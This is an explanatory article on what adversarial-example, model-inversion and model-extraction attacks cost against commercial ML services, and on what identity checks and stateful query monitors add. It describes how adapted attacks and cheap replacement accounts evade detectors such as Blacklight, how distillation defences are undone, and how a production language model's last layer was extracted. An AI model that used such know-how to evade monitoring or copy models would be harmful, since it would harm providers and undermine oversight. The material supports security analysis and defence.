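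NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also accuses six companies of this copying, including the four that Anthropic accused. The agencies say these companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The price of a flat-rate subscription includes the queries. At an assumed $20 a month, each query costs two cents if the account makes 1,000 a month, and 0.2 cents if it makes 10,000.

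Phone verification would have been a minor expense in the February campaigns. At the average American price of 26 cents, 24,000 verifications would have cost $6,240, or 0.04 cents per exchange. Even if each account had cost $10 in total, accounts would have added about 1.5 cents per exchange. At $10 per account, an attacker who loses an account every nine queries, as with RayS, would pay more than a dollar per query.

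### What stronger identity checks cost everyone else

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most. Genuine students, researchers and founders must now pass the same checks. In September 2026, the US agencies also recommended stronger identity verification, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

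Even a phone check can exclude honest people. Google limits how many accounts each phone number can create and how often a number can receive a code. Google's *Verify your account* advises users to try a friend's or family member's number if Google refuses theirs. Someone who shares a phone may therefore need someone else's help to get an account, while a fraudulent buyer can get another number for a few cents.

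Blocking whole phone carriers would hurt even more honest users. In the 2014 study, 41% of users at the most abused carrier, an internet phone provider, were honest, compared with 91–99% at the next seven. Blocking a carrier with 98% honest users would have turned away 49 of them for each abuser. Google chose narrower restrictions, such as allowing some Indian and Indonesian numbers to verify only one account.

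Certifying every user would come closer to Douceur's solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that ensuring one identity per person in practice requires a manual or in-person process, which is expensive and can delay registration in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Some honest people will give up during registration, which is a drawback for a company that wants to grow.

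Such checks may cost a provider much more than they cost an attacker. Suppose a check costs $1 per person and a service has a million honest new users. The provider pays $1 million, not counting the users' time. If the check makes each fraudulent account $5 more expensive, an attacker with 24,000 accounts pays an additional $120,000. Checking only the most suspicious 1% of honest users would cost the provider $10,000, but the attacker would pay the full additional $120,000 only if the provider also checked every fraudulent account.

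A higher account price stops an attack if the accounts it needs cost more in total than success is worth to the attacker. If getting one picture past a filter is worth $50, RayS, which needs 25 accounts, becomes unprofitable when an account costs more than $2. The variant needs 12 accounts and remains profitable up to about $4.17. A check that raised the price to $3 would therefore stop RayS but not the newer variant.

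## How much does monitoring of query histories add to the cost?

A service can also raise the cost of an attack by making each account last for fewer queries. Stateful detection does this by comparing each query with earlier ones. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends a long series of nearly identical images, which few honest users do. When the service detects such a series, it can close the account or refuse to answer.

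In 2019, Chen and colleagues built a detector of this kind for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. The detector stores these lists for each account and calculates the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If this distance is below a threshold, the service closes the account, so an attack uses up one account for each detection before it succeeds.

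The next table gives the results for three targeted attacks that used only labels. In it, queries cost $1.50 per thousand, which is Google's price, and accounts cost 26 cents each, the average cost of passing a phone check with an American number.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Queries | Detections | Query fees | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | $22 | $75 |
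| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | $488 | $1,658 |
| NES, adapted to the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | $20 | $25 |

The detector caught each of the two unmodified attacks about once every 51 queries. This is close to its maximum rate, since it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. It caught the adapted attack, which disguised its queries, about once every 138 queries. If the attacker has to buy a new account for 26 cents after each detection, the detector adds about 0.51 cents to each query of an unmodified attack and 0.19 cents to each query of the adapted one, compared with a fee of 0.15 cents per query.

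The adapted attack failed on 24% of pictures. If a failed attempt uses as many accounts as a successful one, the attacker needs about 128 accounts per adversarial example. Another adapted attack, which used a surrogate model, caused 82 detections per attempt but succeeded on 14% of pictures, so it would need almost 600 accounts per success.

### Avoiding detection with a single account

Chen and colleagues also estimated what the adapted attack would cost an attacker who had only one account and wanted to avoid all 97 detections. Their estimate depends on how the provider limits the detector's memory.

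If the detector stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for the stored queries to expire before every query that would trigger a detection. This takes 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or more than a year, while the fee stays at about $20.

If the detector instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to replace them with unrelated ones each time. This takes about 97 × 10,000 = 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector. At Google's rate limit, the attacker could send these queries in about nine hours. Storing queries for a fixed time is therefore the stronger deterrent if the picture will soon lose its value, while storing a fixed number is stronger if the attacker is patient but short of money.

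The provider pays very little for either kind of memory. An account that sent queries at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices. Chen and colleagues put the cost of storing 10,000 queries at $0.0007 per user per month, although the cost calculated from their inputs is about $0.00013. Storing that many queries for each of a million users would therefore cost between $130 and $700 a month.

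These figures understate the cost of avoiding every detection, because the thought experiment assumes that the attacker knows in advance which queries would trigger one. A real attacker doesn't know this, since the provider keeps the similarity network secret. The thought experiment also limits the attacker to one account, which overstates the cost for an attacker who can get more. That attacker could let the service close 97 accounts, which would cost about $25 instead of $1,500.

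Replacing accounts is cheaper than refilling the memory if an account costs less than about $15. A phone check costs far less, but a paid service may also require separate payment cards and identity documents, which could raise the total above $15. On the other hand, an attacker sending 138 queries per account would stay well within Google's free monthly allowance and might not have to pay the $20 fee.

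Closing an account also gives the attacker a clue about which pictures the detector flags as similar. The provider can reveal less by waiting a little before closing it. Under one schedule that Chen and colleagues propose, each account gets at most 10% more queries, so the adapted attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97.

### Memory per account and shared memory

The 2019 detector has no history for a new account, so an attacker can avoid being linked to earlier queries for the price of another account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker owns many accounts and internet addresses and, after each ban, continues the same attack from another one. Its defence, also called Blacklight, therefore compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. It refuses to answer close matches and doesn't rely on closing accounts.

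Li and colleagues tested both defences on CIFAR-10 against attackers who continued after each detection. They succeeded on 78% to 100% of images against the 2019 detector, depending on the attack, but on none against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. The 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, so the attacker still received useful answers to nearly all of them. Blacklight flagged at least 96% of the queries in four of the five attacks and 69% in the fifth, the Boundary Attack.

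If the service keeps a separate query history for each account, the additional cost is the number of detections times the price of an account. If all accounts share one history, the price of an account hardly matters, but the attacker pays for refused queries and loses time. Blacklight's operator clears the shared history periodically, such as once a day. Li and colleagues calculated how long an attack would take if the attacker stopped at every refusal and continued after the next reset. The fastest attack would need 1,125 queries, which would cost less than $2 at Google's price, and 1,092 resets, which would take about three years.

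Cheap accounts therefore weaken a defense that keeps a separate query history for each account much more than one that keeps a shared history. If each account cost $100, 97 detections would add $9,700 to the cost of an attack, and separate histories might be enough to make it unprofitable.

Keeping a separate query history for each account also becomes less effective as attacks need fewer queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) got past the 2019 detector with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. At 26 cents each, the accounts would cost $0.52 to $5.46. The detector still caught the attacks about once every 50 queries, but the attacks needed only 67 to 1,063 queries in total. Some were easier than the 2019 attacks because they were untargeted or used confidence scores.

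Blacklight can detect an attack much sooner, often after two to seven queries. To simulate more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only a small sample of the queries from each older attack. Blacklight still detected 89% to 100% of the attacks with 50 queries each, and 31% to 100% with ten. These simulations are only a rough guide to modern attacks, which use a different method to select their few queries.

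### The added cost in 2023

Adapted attacks soon weakened the deterrent effect of defences such as Blacklight, which keep a shared memory of past queries. Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks to these defences. For every combination of dataset and defence they tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the defences often added less than $1 to the cost of an adversarial example. The largest increase was about $18, for a targeted label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier.

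These figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. Against Blacklight, the ImageNet attack succeeded on only 50% of pictures, and each success took an average of 27,620 queries. If every failed attempt ran to the cap of 100,000 queries, the attacker would pay for about 127,600 queries per success, or $128 to $191. That is much more than $18, but the attacker no longer has to wait three years.

Researchers have since developed defences against the adapted attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, assume that switching accounts costs the attacker almost nothing, so they use a memory shared across accounts. The adapted attacks succeeded in 4% of cases against their defence and 78% against Blacklight. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that two adapted attacks never succeeded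 against their defence within 50,000 queries. At Google's price, each failed attempt of that length would cost $75.

Both results come from the defences' own developers, who used attack methods designed for earlier defences. Blacklight also had a perfect record until researchers adapted their attacks to it. The attacks in Lee and colleagues' test may also have been relatively weak. They never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, but Feng and colleagues had reported that adapted versions of the same two attacks succeeded there 82% and 98% of the time, using well under 5,000 queries on average. The newer defences may make attacks much more expensive, but these tests don't establish by how much.

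### False alarms

For the provider, the main drawback of monitoring is probably false alarms. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary queries, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless pictures a month has a 63% chance of triggering at least one at the 0.1% rate, and could lose the account.

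A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries would raise 1,000 false alarms a day at a service that receives a million such queries. If an employee had to check each alarm at an assumed cost of $1, the checks would cost $1,000 a day, while the queries would bring in $1,500 at Google's starting price. If one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a million queries would include only 100 that the detector should flag, so most checks would find nothing.

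Refusing a query harms an honest customer less than closing the account, which is one reason Blacklight only refuses queries. But a query history shared across accounts can cause false alarms that separate histories would avoid, such as when two customers send the same popular picture.

The rate also depends heavily on what customers send. Frames from a video or a fixed camera resemble each other as closely as an attack's queries do. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested defences on YouTube videos and found that Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA, another defence with a shared memory, flagged 23.66%. Their own defence flagged 0.23%. It links each query to the most similar earlier one and checks for the pattern an attack forms over many queries, so a few similar pictures aren't enough to trigger it.

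A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but then the defence misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) gives a mathematical upper bound on the detection rate of such a defence, which falls as the false alarm rate falls. Lee and colleagues measured a large trade-off of this kind in 2026. With its standard ImageNet settings, Blacklight detected all 100 attack series they tested, but also flagged 96 of 100 harmless series of camera stills. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the camera series but detected only 41 of the attacks.

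Additional information can improve the trade-off. Lee and colleagues' defence finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's confidence scores for them follow a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to shift in one direction, while those for camera stills vary without a clear trend. In the same test, this defence detected every attack and flagged none of the harmless series.

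However, a trend takes several queries to appear. The defence needed an average of 45 queries to detect an attack on an ImageNet classifier, while DPAttack needs a median of only 39 to succeed. Many DPAttack attacks might therefore finish before the defence detects them, though nobody has reported testing the two against each other. Query Provenance Analysis has a similar weakness. It needed an average of about 20 queries to detect an attack, and two adapted attacks still succeeded on 18% and 20% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks can sometimes succeed within ten queries.

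### Storage, delay and accuracy

Storage is still cheap even with a shared memory. Blacklight uses about 2 gigabytes per million queries, which would cost about five cents a month at the 2019 storage price. The defence that Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 needed at most about 25 megabytes of memory for series of roughly 30,000 queries.

The delay is also small for image services. Query Provenance Analysis added an average of 1.86 to 14.51 milliseconds per query, depending on the dataset. Lee and colleagues processed about 30,000 queries in one minute for CIFAR-10 and in two and a half minutes for ImageNet, or about 2 and 5 milliseconds per query. They used an ordinary processor, so the provider wouldn't need additional graphics chips.

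Monitoring can take longer for language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a monitor that looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions over several queries. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per query, and about 99 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%. It handled 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for filters that examine each query separately. A provider that switched from such a filter to AdvGuard would need about 60% to 80% more computing capacity to check the same traffic.

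None of this monitoring raises the cost of a transfer attack that sends only the finished adversarial example, because there is no series of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models. This reduced the success rate of one untargeted transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. That is 68 more wrong labels for every 1,000 ordinary pictures, compared with about one false alarm from the detector.

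## What do attacks that copy or invert a model cost?

An attacker who wants to get one picture past a classifier only needs to know how the classifier treats changes to that picture. Model extraction, which copies a model, requires the model's answers to every kind of input the copy should handle, and this can take millions of queries. Model inversion, which uses a model's answers to reconstruct what its training data looked like, can also take millions. To reconstruct the face of a person a recognition system has learned to identify, for example, the attacker has to search among all possible faces without a picture to start from.

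In return, the attacker gets something reusable. A copied model answers further queries without a fee and can serve as the surrogate in later transfer attacks. Preparing to reconstruct one face also helps with the next. The cost per result therefore depends on how many results the attacker wants.

### A fixed cost and a cost per face

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, separate the queries that an inversion attack makes once for each target model from those it repeats for each person:

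total queries = preparation + (people × queries per person)

The paper that introduces the SMILE attack compares it with two earlier ones, Mirror and RLBMI. The last three columns of the table below give the total queries for 1, 10 and 50 people, along with the fee at $0.001 per query, the lowest price the paper gives for commercial face recognition.

| Attack | Preparation | Queries per person | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
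|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 ($120) | 300,000 ($300) | 1.1 million ($1,100) |
| RLBMI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 ($80) | 800,000 ($800) | 4 million ($4,000) |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 ($3.50) | 12,500 ($12.50) | 52,500 ($52.50) |

RLBMI is cheaper than Mirror for one person, but Mirror is cheaper for two or more. Mirror's average fee per person falls from $120 for one person to $22 for 50, while RLBMI's stays at $80. The paper's claim that SMILE needs about 5% of the queries of earlier attacks fits the comparison with Mirror for 50 people. For one person, SMILE needs only about 3% of Mirror's queries.

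SMILE first sends the target 2,500 computer-generated faces and trains a surrogate on the scores it returns. The attacker can then use the surrogate to search for a person's face without querying the target, and uses the 1,000 queries per person only to improve the result on the target.

When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a model that could identify 8,631 people, about 66% of those people were never the model's top answer. Doubling the number of faces hardly changed this, because most of the new faces resembled people who already had many matches. SMILE therefore also uses the lower-ranked names in each answer.

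The cost of a usable result depends on how often the attack succeeds. The researchers count a reconstruction as successful if a second recognition model, trained on the same people, ranks the right person first. On one ResNet-50 target, with the better of two image generators, Mirror succeeded for 45% of people, RLBMI for 63% and SMILE for 69%. For an attack on 50 people, the cost per success was about $49 for Mirror, $126 for RLBMI and $1.53 for SMILE. RLBMI's success rate is probably too high, because some of its pictures were badly distorted and fooled the second model much as an adversarial example would.

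Developers can train a model to reveal less about its training data. Against eight models with such defences, SMILE succeeded for only 6% to 31% of people, at a cost of about $3 to $17 per success. These sums are still small, but the researchers attacked only models they had downloaded or trained themselves. A commercial service might return fewer scores, and it might notice 1,000 queries with similar faces. SMILE also depends on an existing face recognition model and image generator, which are free to use but cost money to train.

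Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) tested inversion without such help in *GAMIN*, an older attack that assumes the attacker knows nothing about the target's design or training data. The attack trained a surrogate and an image generator from scratch for each label. Against classifiers of handwritten digits, it needed an average of 320,000 queries per digit, which would cost $320 at the price above. They estimate six hours per attack, assuming 70 milliseconds per query.

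The stated limit of 1.28 million queries per digit is based on 64 queries per training step, but the attack makes 128, so the true limit was probably twice as high. Even with this many queries, the results were often unrecognisable. Thirteen volunteers identified the right digit 55% of the time for the simplest target and 21% for the most complex one.

### What a copy of a classifier costs

In a typical extraction attack, the attacker collects inputs, sends them to the target and trains a new model on the answers. In the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, most attacks with real pictures used at most 50,000 queries, and at most one per picture in the target's training set. At list prices, 50,000 queries cost $50 to $75.

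Attackers who have no suitable pictures can use a data-free attack, in which they train the copy entirely on artificial ones, often from a generator that they train at the same time. The review found that such attacks need an average of more than 100 queries per picture in the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, that is more than five million queries, or at least $4,200 at Amazon and $7,500 at Google. The lack of real pictures makes the fee roughly a hundred times as high.

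CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and nobody knows whether data-free attacks would work on larger ones. At the same ratio of 100 queries per training picture, copying a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures would take 128 million queries. These would cost about $45,000 with Amazon's volume discounts and take about a month at 50 queries per second. Oliynyk and colleagues don't consider these attacks a practical threat to complex tasks.

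Text classifiers have proved cheaper to copy without relevant data. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models built on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly. They made their queries from Wikipedia text and deliberately garbled the questions and some of the sentences. The scores for finding answers in a passage are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

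| Task | Queries | Estimated fee | Score of the original | Score of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Finding answers in a passage | 87,599 | $115.01 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1% | 66.8% |
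| The same, with 50 times as many queries | 471,350 | $516.05 | 76.1% | 72.7% |

Always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time, which makes the $5.42 copy less of a bargain. Nobody paid these fees, because the researchers attacked their own models. Google sold a service for sentiment analysis but not for the other three tasks, so the researchers estimated those fees from its prices for sentiment and entity analysis. They also calculated the fees from the length of the original training texts, not from the queries the attack sent.

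More queries soon stop helping. The sentiment copy already reached 89.6% with a tenth of the queries used for the result in the table, and ten times as many queries didn't improve on that result. Returning only labels, without scores, didn't help the provider much either, since the copies lost less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks the researchers tested. Losing the scores matters much less for copying a model than for finding an adversarial example, because a label alone is still useful for training a copy.

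The attacks are cheap partly because BERT had already learned a lot about language before the first query. When Krishna and colleagues trained a network that started with only ready-made word vectors, the F1 score for finding answers fell from 86.1 to 58.9. The same network reached 79.5 when trained on real questions, so its size doesn't explain the drop.

Query fees also leave out the cost of training the copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) examines attacks that copy embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. It estimates the query fees at about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the total cost of the attack at under $300.

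### Twenty million queries for four dollars

When a service charges by the token, the number of queries can be a very poor guide to the fee. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of ada, a small OpenAI model, for about $4 with up to 20 million queries. Even one million queries to an image service would cost $1,000 or more.

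A language model's last layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Because l is much larger than h, every new list of scores after about h prompts is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An attacker can use this pattern to find h, and can use the lists to recover the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

OpenAI's interface showed the scores of only five tokens at a time, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker could use one token as a reference and learn four new scores per query, so a simple version of the attack takes about h × l ÷ 4 queries. For ada, where h is 1,024 and l, the vocabulary size, is about 50,000, that is roughly 13 million queries. Each query could use just one input token and one output token, which kept the fee low.

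Carlini and colleagues measure money by the number of tokens and, because of rate limits, time by the number of queries. An attack can reduce one by increasing the other, but a longer answer sometimes reduces both. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, each query carried seven tokens of overhead. Lengthening the answer from one token to ten raised the number of scores revealed per query from 4 to 40 and cut the tokens needed per score from 2.25 to 0.45.

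Extracting the same layer of babbage, a larger model, cost $12. The researchers paid about $200 and $800 to find only the value of h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The often-quoted costs of $2,000 and $8,000 for extracting the full layer are estimates, because the researchers didn't carry out those attacks.

None of these sums would buy a working copy of a model. The researchers recovered a single layer, for which they saw no immediate practical use, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the paper suggests preventing customers from adjusting scores and seeing them in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

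### Queries and prompts are separate costs

A copy of a whole language model has to learn from the target's answers, so the attacker needs good questions. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose describing such an attacker by three things:

- The query budget Q is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the model.
- The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has.
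- The interface profile P describes what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer and what comes back. It covers, for example, whether the provider shows token probabilities or replaces the model's reasoning with a summary.

Extraction research has usually sent each prompt once, which makes Q and D equal. But the attacker pays for them differently. Another call with an old prompt costs only the fee, while a new prompt also has to be written or found. With the training of the copy included, the cost is

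extraction cost = (D × cost per prompt) + (Q × fee per query) + training

Suppose a good prompt costs ten cents and a call costs one cent. An attacker with 5,231 prompts who sends each once pays about $523 for the prompts and $52 for the calls. Sending every prompt a second time adds $52, but doubling the number of prompts adds $575. If the attacker can use random words or artificial pictures, prompts cost almost nothing and call fees make up most of the total. A total such as the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first allegation against Chinese companies doesn't show how many prompts the copiers had to prepare.

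The distinction can also change whether a defence seems to work. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, in which the provider alters the model's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training a copy. The method's developers had sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems to the protected model once. They reported that the copy's accuracy fell by about 40% when the provider accepted a 20% drop in the original model's accuracy.

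Libon and colleagues kept the same problems but let the attacker resubmit those the model had answered wrongly. They also deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training, which required no queries. With twice as many queries as problems, the copy almost fully recovered its accuracy at the three mildest settings of the defence. At one cent per call, the additional queries would cost $52.

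However, an attacker must know the right answers to repeat only the wrong ones, and one who writes new problems would also have to solve them.

The copy's accuracy also depended on the interface. It rose by about another five percentage points when the attacker could make every answer begin with the word "First". Some providers, such as DeepSeek, let customers write the start of an answer, but Anthropic has removed this option from its recent models.

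Libon and colleagues suggest that a realistic Q should allow an attacker at least as many attempts per prompt as an honest customer needs, because honest customers also have to ask again when a defence makes the model's answers worse. A stronger defence then implies a larger query budget for the attacker.

The framework assigns no cost to what the attacker does on their own computers, because the provider can't control it. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but an estimate of the attack's cost has to include this work.

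### Is copying cheaper than training a model?

Libon and colleagues recommend setting an attacker's budgets relative to the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Copying makes financial sense only if it costs less than the alternative. But Oliynyk and colleagues point out that nobody has a good method for estimating what a model costs to build, and that query fees are only a lower bound on the cost of copying it.

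Someone who can fine-tune BERT on a service's answers can also fine-tune it on examples labelled by people, so the cost of copying is often better compared with the cost of labelling than with the cost of training from scratch. Krishna and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, since they also trained the original models on parts of their data. For yes-or-no questions, about 4,700 human-labelled examples gave the same accuracy as 47,000 queries. The queries would cost about $52, so copying is cheaper if each labelled example costs more than about 1.1 cents.

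A model trained on 39,000 labelled examples judged whether one sentence follows from another with 81.9% accuracy. The best copy reached 79.7%, using almost two million queries at an estimated cost of $1,900. Human labels would be cheaper than copying, and more effective, if each example cost less than five cents. An attacker would probably need fewer queries with more relevant text than garbled Wikipedia sentences. But a developer also has to pay for work besides labelling, such as experiments with designs that don't work.

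The comparison also misleads if the copy can't do what the original does. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which open language models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but remained much less accurate about facts. Comparing the cost of such a copy with that of developing ChatGPT would greatly overstate the saving.

Many attackers, however, need only some of the original's abilities. In another study the review cites, copies of image classifiers did better for the same number of queries when they had to reproduce only some of the classes. An attacker who wants one ability should compare the cost of copying it with the cost of developing only that ability, or of using a public model that already has it.

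## What do benchmarks report about queries, and what do they leave out?

Most published query counts come from experiments on models that researchers run on their own computers, where queries cost almost nothing and no provider can close the attacker's account. To estimate what the same attack would cost against a commercial service, a reader has to know how the researchers counted queries.

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to compare attacks under common rules. It includes 29 query-based attacks, 16 score-based and 13 decision-based. They tested these on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. The targets were six CIFAR-10 classifiers, two of them robustly trained, and eight ImageNet classifiers, three of them robustly trained. In the main comparison, attacks had to stay within an l-infinity limit of 0.03 (7.65/255) or an l2 limit of 3.

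The benchmark has three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds before the cap.
- The average query number is the mean over successful attacks only.
- The median query number is the middle value, also over successful attacks only.

Zheng and colleagues cap untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries per picture and targeted attacks at 100,000. They chose the higher cap because most targeted attacks would otherwise fail on every picture. At Google's list price for labels, reaching these caps would cost $15 and $150 per picture.

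A sample of 1,000 pictures is large enough to compare attacks. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of that size, the averages hardly changed and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But the number of queries for individual pictures varied widely.

### Success at different budgets

In untargeted tests on a ResNet-50, almost all the score-based attacks reached a high success rate before the query cap, and they differed mainly in how many queries they needed to get there. Four attacks that use a surrogate model needed the fewest, while AdvFlow also reached a high success rate but used many queries on every picture. An attacker who can make 10,000 queries per picture could use nearly any of these attacks, but one limited to a few hundred has to choose carefully.

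Success rates are less informative for decision-based attacks, because these start from a picture that already has a wrong label. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured how quickly each attack reduced the size of the change, and RayS again did much better than OPT and Sign-OPT.

### Counting the failures

Averages over successful attacks leave out every query that the attacker spends on failures. This invented example compares two attacks under a cap of 10,000 queries:

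| Invented attack | Success rate | Average queries when successful | Failures per success | Expected queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 0.67 | about 6,870 |
| B | 95% | 800 | 0.05 | about 1,330 |

The last column comes from the formula

expected queries per success = m + ((1 − s) ÷ s) × B

where m is the average number of queries in a successful attempt, s is the success rate and B is the cap. For every success, there are on average (1 − s) ÷ s failures, each of which uses B queries. Judging by the average over successes, attack A is four times as efficient as attack B. But at Google's price, a success costs about $10.30 with A and $2 with B.

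Zheng and colleagues also divide the average number of queries by the success rate to measure how hard a model is to attack. This gives 333 for attack A and 842 for attack B, so A still looks better. The result equals the expected number of queries per success only if failed attempts use as many queries on average as successful ones, but most failed attempts continue until the cap.

The difference can be just as large for real attacks. GuidedRay's median of 644.5 queries covers only the 40.2% of pictures on which it succeeded under a cap of 5,000. If every failure ran to the cap, the failures would add about 7,400 queries per success.

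Ignoring failures also makes some defences look weaker than they are. In the BlackboxBench tests, successful attacks on robustly trained classifiers used about as many queries as successful attacks on an ordinary one, but attacks succeeded much less often. In most cases, adding random noise to each input raised the number of queries but hardly reduced the success rate. In another invented example, robust training lowers an attack's success rate from 95% to 50%, with a cap of 100,000 queries and an average of 5,000 when the attack succeeds. The reported average stays at 5,000, but the expected number of queries per success, counting those spent on failed attacks, rises from about 10,300 to 105,000.

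### When the attacker can stop early

A real attacker doesn't have to follow a researcher's query cap and can give up on a picture sooner to try another. If all of attack A's successes come within the first 1,000 queries, stopping there lowers its average from 6,870 to about 870 queries per success, which is fewer than attack B needs under the original cap. Attack B might also need fewer queries per success with a lower cap, but its average doesn't show how many fewer. Calculating that would require the success rate at several budgets.

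In Liu and colleagues' results, DPAttack succeeded on every picture with an average of 180 queries, and on 66% of them within 100. An attacker who stopped after 100 queries on each picture would need an average of at most 100 ÷ 0.66, or about 152, queries per success. The same calculation reduces the average from 249 to at most 202 for ADBA, and from 522 to at most 400 for RayS.

This saves queries only for an attacker who can switch to another picture. An attacker who needs one particular picture has to continue or give up. With attack A, this attacker has a 40% chance of spending $15 at Google's price and getting nothing.

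### Stopping rules, starting points and pixels

Query counts also depend on when researchers consider an attack finished. Debenedetti and colleagues used an l2 distance of 10 and reported a median of 4,555 queries for the Boundary Attack, which needs over 100,000 to find small perturbations reliably. At Google's price, 4,555 queries cost about $7 per picture, while over 100,000 cost at least $150. BlackboxBench uses a much stricter l2 limit of 3, so counts from the two studies aren't comparable.

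The permitted perturbation has a similar effect on success rates. In Zheng and colleagues' test, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images when the l-infinity limit was 1/255. When the limit was 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other score-based attack succeeded on 100%.

A good starting picture can also make a targeted attack much more successful, as GuidedRay's results with more example pictures showed. If researchers provide that picture, the query count doesn't include the work of finding it.

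Two targeted attacks can also have different query counts simply because their developers chose target labels differently. Zheng and colleagues used the label in the middle of the target model's ranking for each picture. The runner-up would usually be easier to reach, and the lowest-ranked label harder.

Pictures that the classifier mislabels before the attack begins can also distort the average query count. In a chart of queries per picture, Zheng and colleagues recorded zero for score-based attacks that had no valid starting point, but left such cases out for decision-based attacks. Their ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet pictures. If an attack needs 400 queries on each of the others, counting the mislabelled ones as zero would lower its average to 304.

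Most attacks have settings such as the step size or the number of random directions per estimate. BlackboxBench uses the values recommended in the original papers, if there are any. Otherwise, the researchers looked for values that worked and kept them fixed across types of attack. This rule is reasonable, but it favours attacks whose developers had already tuned them for the same data and models.

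Benchmark results usually omit the queries that researchers use to tune an attack. An attacker who tunes on the real target has to pay for those queries, and one who tunes on a surrogate may end up with worse settings. The omission matters most for attacks that need few queries, such as DPAttack, which uses about 15 per image just to find a suitable pattern size.

Attacks can also waste queries because real services accept only whole-number pixel values. An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, moves each value by about a third of one step. Rounding restores the original picture, so the attacker uses a query and learns nothing new.

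Unknown preprocessing can waste queries in a similar way. Many services shrink, crop or compress a picture before classifying it. Suppose a service reduces an 896-by-896-pixel picture to 224 by 224 by averaging 4-by-4 blocks. Independent random changes within a block partly cancel out, so the typical change that reaches the classifier is a quarter as large. An attacker who knows about the reduction can change whole blocks together, but may first need some queries to discover it. A test in which the attacker sends exactly the pixels that the model receives does not measure these extra queries.

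### Unequal knowledge

Two attacks with the same query count can require very different preparation. Suya and colleagues survey 164 attacks and classify them by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the answers contain, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. They also note whether each attack uses models that someone else trained.

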